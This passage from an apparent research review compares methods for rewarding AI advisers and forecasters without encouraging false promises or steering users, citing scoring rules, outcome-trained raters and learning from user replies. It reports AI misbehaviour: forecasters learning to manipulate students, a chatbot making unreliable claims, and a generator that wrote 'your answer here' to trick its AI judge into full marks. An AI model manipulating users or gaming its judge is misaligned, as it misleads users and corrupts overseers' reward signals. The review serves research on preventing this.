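One solution is for the decision-maker to choose partly at random. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that strict incentives for honesty about every option require some chance of taking each one. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) divides the score for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If the student takes the less promising course 1% of the time, the score for that course's forecast is multiplied by 100 when they take it. Each forecast then adds the same amount to the total score on average, however likely the student is to take each course, so steering the student doesn't raise the expected score.

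Few students would accept a 1% chance of taking a course they had been told was bad. In a simulation, though, no real student has to take it, so developers could simulate both courses and score both forecasts.

Hudson's own solution uses two forecasters and rewards each with its score minus the other's. Steering the student towards a predictable course improves both scores, so the advantage cancels out. In a small simulated environment, this training reduced manipulation that the forecasters had already learned. The proof assumes both forecasters know the true probabilities, which is unlikely in practice.

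### Giving the adviser a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what reward would make an expert both recommend the best action and describe its prospects honestly. In their model, the decision-maker always follows the recommendation, and the reward can depend only on the expert's report and the outcome.

They prove that such a reward can strictly encourage honesty about only one feature of the recommended action's outcome, its expected utility. Rewarding accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of a particular result, would favour actions that are easy to predict. Leaving aside private information that the decision-maker may have, they also prove that the reward must take the form

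f(m) · u + g(m)

where m is the expected utility that the expert reports and u is the utility that the decision-maker actually gets. The number f(m) can't be negative. It works like a number of shares in the decision-maker's success, with g(m) covering their price.

A simple version pays m · u − m²/2, provided that expected utilities are positive. Suppose one course is worth 0.5 to a student on average and another 0.2. The expected payments are as follows:

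| Recommendation | Reported value | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Better course | 0.5 (honest) | 0.125 |
| Better course | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Worse course | 0.2 (honest) | 0.020 |
| Worse course | 0.9 | −0.225 |

The adviser does best by recommending the better course and describing it honestly, but only because the payment depends on how well the student does. If f(m) is zero, the payment doesn't depend on this, and the adviser has no reason to prefer the better course.

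Within this model, developers therefore can't reward good recommendations without also giving the expert a stake in the outcome. That stake is harmless in the model because the expert can affect the result only through its recommendation. A real adviser may have other ways to affect it, such as discouraging customers from returning a bad television. Hudson adds that someone must first specify the user's utility correctly, and that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the user wants or how honestly they report it.

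The proof doesn't apply when developers can value a recommendation without anyone following it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring the recommended action against an external fact, whether or not the user takes the advice. In the shop, recommending a 4K television to someone who needs 8K would score −1 even if the customer walked away. The chatbot would gain by recommending the right set but not by pressuring the customer to buy it. This requires facts that the adviser can't influence, such as those in a product table. For careers, developers could use the results of earlier students, but those may not show how well the same path would suit a new student.

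### Training the rater on results

Past outcomes can also improve foresight ratings. A forecaster learns from old advice and its results, then rates new advice before its result exists. Since the new result can't affect the rating, the adviser can't earn reward by influencing that result. This satisfies MONA's requirement that approval not depend on the actual outcome of the agent's actions.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system for research ideas in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained models to predict which of two papers would receive more citations, using about 720,000 pairs matched by field and date. Training raised one small model's accuracy from 64.7% to 80.9% on papers published after the training period. They used that model to supply the reward for training an idea generator, which read a paper and wrote a title and abstract for a follow-up.

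A panel of three other models preferred the trained generator's ideas to the untrained generator's 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the small model supplying the reward had not first learned from citations. Learning from outcomes therefore helped, but most of the improvement over an even split came without it. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have succeeded. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) also reports gains from a learned measure of impact, again judged by models.

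This gap matters because an abstract written before the research promises results that don't exist yet. The forecaster was trained on abstracts of finished papers, which usually described results already obtained. A generator can describe an impressive result that its idea would never produce, and the forecaster's training data contained few examples of this.

The television shop would have the same problem. Training made the chatbot's "yes" much less reliable, so a forecaster that had learned from the old conversations would overestimate how reliable the new chatbot's answers are. Giving the forecaster the product table would help.

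Optimisation can also exploit stranger errors in a judge. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a research-idea generator that learned to write "your answer here" in place of an answer. Its AI judge had the real paper's abstract, so it filled in the missing idea itself and gave full marks. The average reward rose from near zero to near 1 before the researchers read some of the high-scoring outputs and changed the judge. A forecaster could fail in a similar way, although this judge had not learned from outcomes.

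Developers can retrain the forecaster as results of the new advice come in. This corrects some errors but also lets the adviser influence the forecasts again, so a disabled alarm could count as a success.

A forecaster trained on outcomes to predict average utility would rank the safe savings plan above the speculative one, whereas a single simulated outcome could favour the speculative plan by luck. But the forecaster may still reward wording that usually leads people to decisions with high measured utility, including wording that pressures them.

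### Learning from the user's next message

Later information can also correct an answer without a separate rating. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) showed a model the user's next message and calculated how this changed the probability of each word in the original answer. They then trained the model towards the revised probabilities. For example, if a user complains that an answer was too long, the unnecessary words become less likely.

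Training on 14,000 real conversations slightly improved an 8-billion-parameter model's scores on instruction-following tests. But users usually reply before they see the consequences of the advice. A shopper who believes the false claim about 8K will probably just say thank you, and training on that reply won't teach the model to correct the claim.

### How the methods compare

Nobody has tested these methods against one another on the same task, so the evidence in the table comes from different settings.

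| Method | Reward for false promises | Reward for steering outcomes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight simulation | Small for claims that the simulated outcome tests | Yes, through the user's decision and later simulated events | Simulating an outcome for each conversation | Large gains in Liang and colleagues' shop and a study with 200 people, all from one team |
| Fact checks, critiques and debate | Remains for claims that the checker can't refute | None from actual results | A checker that has the relevant facts | Mixed for raters; Kenton and colleagues found less reward hacking in mathematics |
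| Scored probabilities | None if the score outweighs the rating, but unscored claims escape | None for fixed facts; otherwise a reward for making events predictable | Waiting for answers, or looking them up | Better forecasts in Turtel and colleagues' experiments, which did not involve advice |
| A share of the user's utility | None in theory | Yes, by design | Measuring utility correctly | Proofs by Oesterheld and Conitzer |
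| Outcome-trained rater | Remains where the forecaster is wrong | None from the new result, but the forecaster can favour tactics that scored well before | Collecting past results and retraining | Tong and colleagues predicted citations well but did not test the new ideas |
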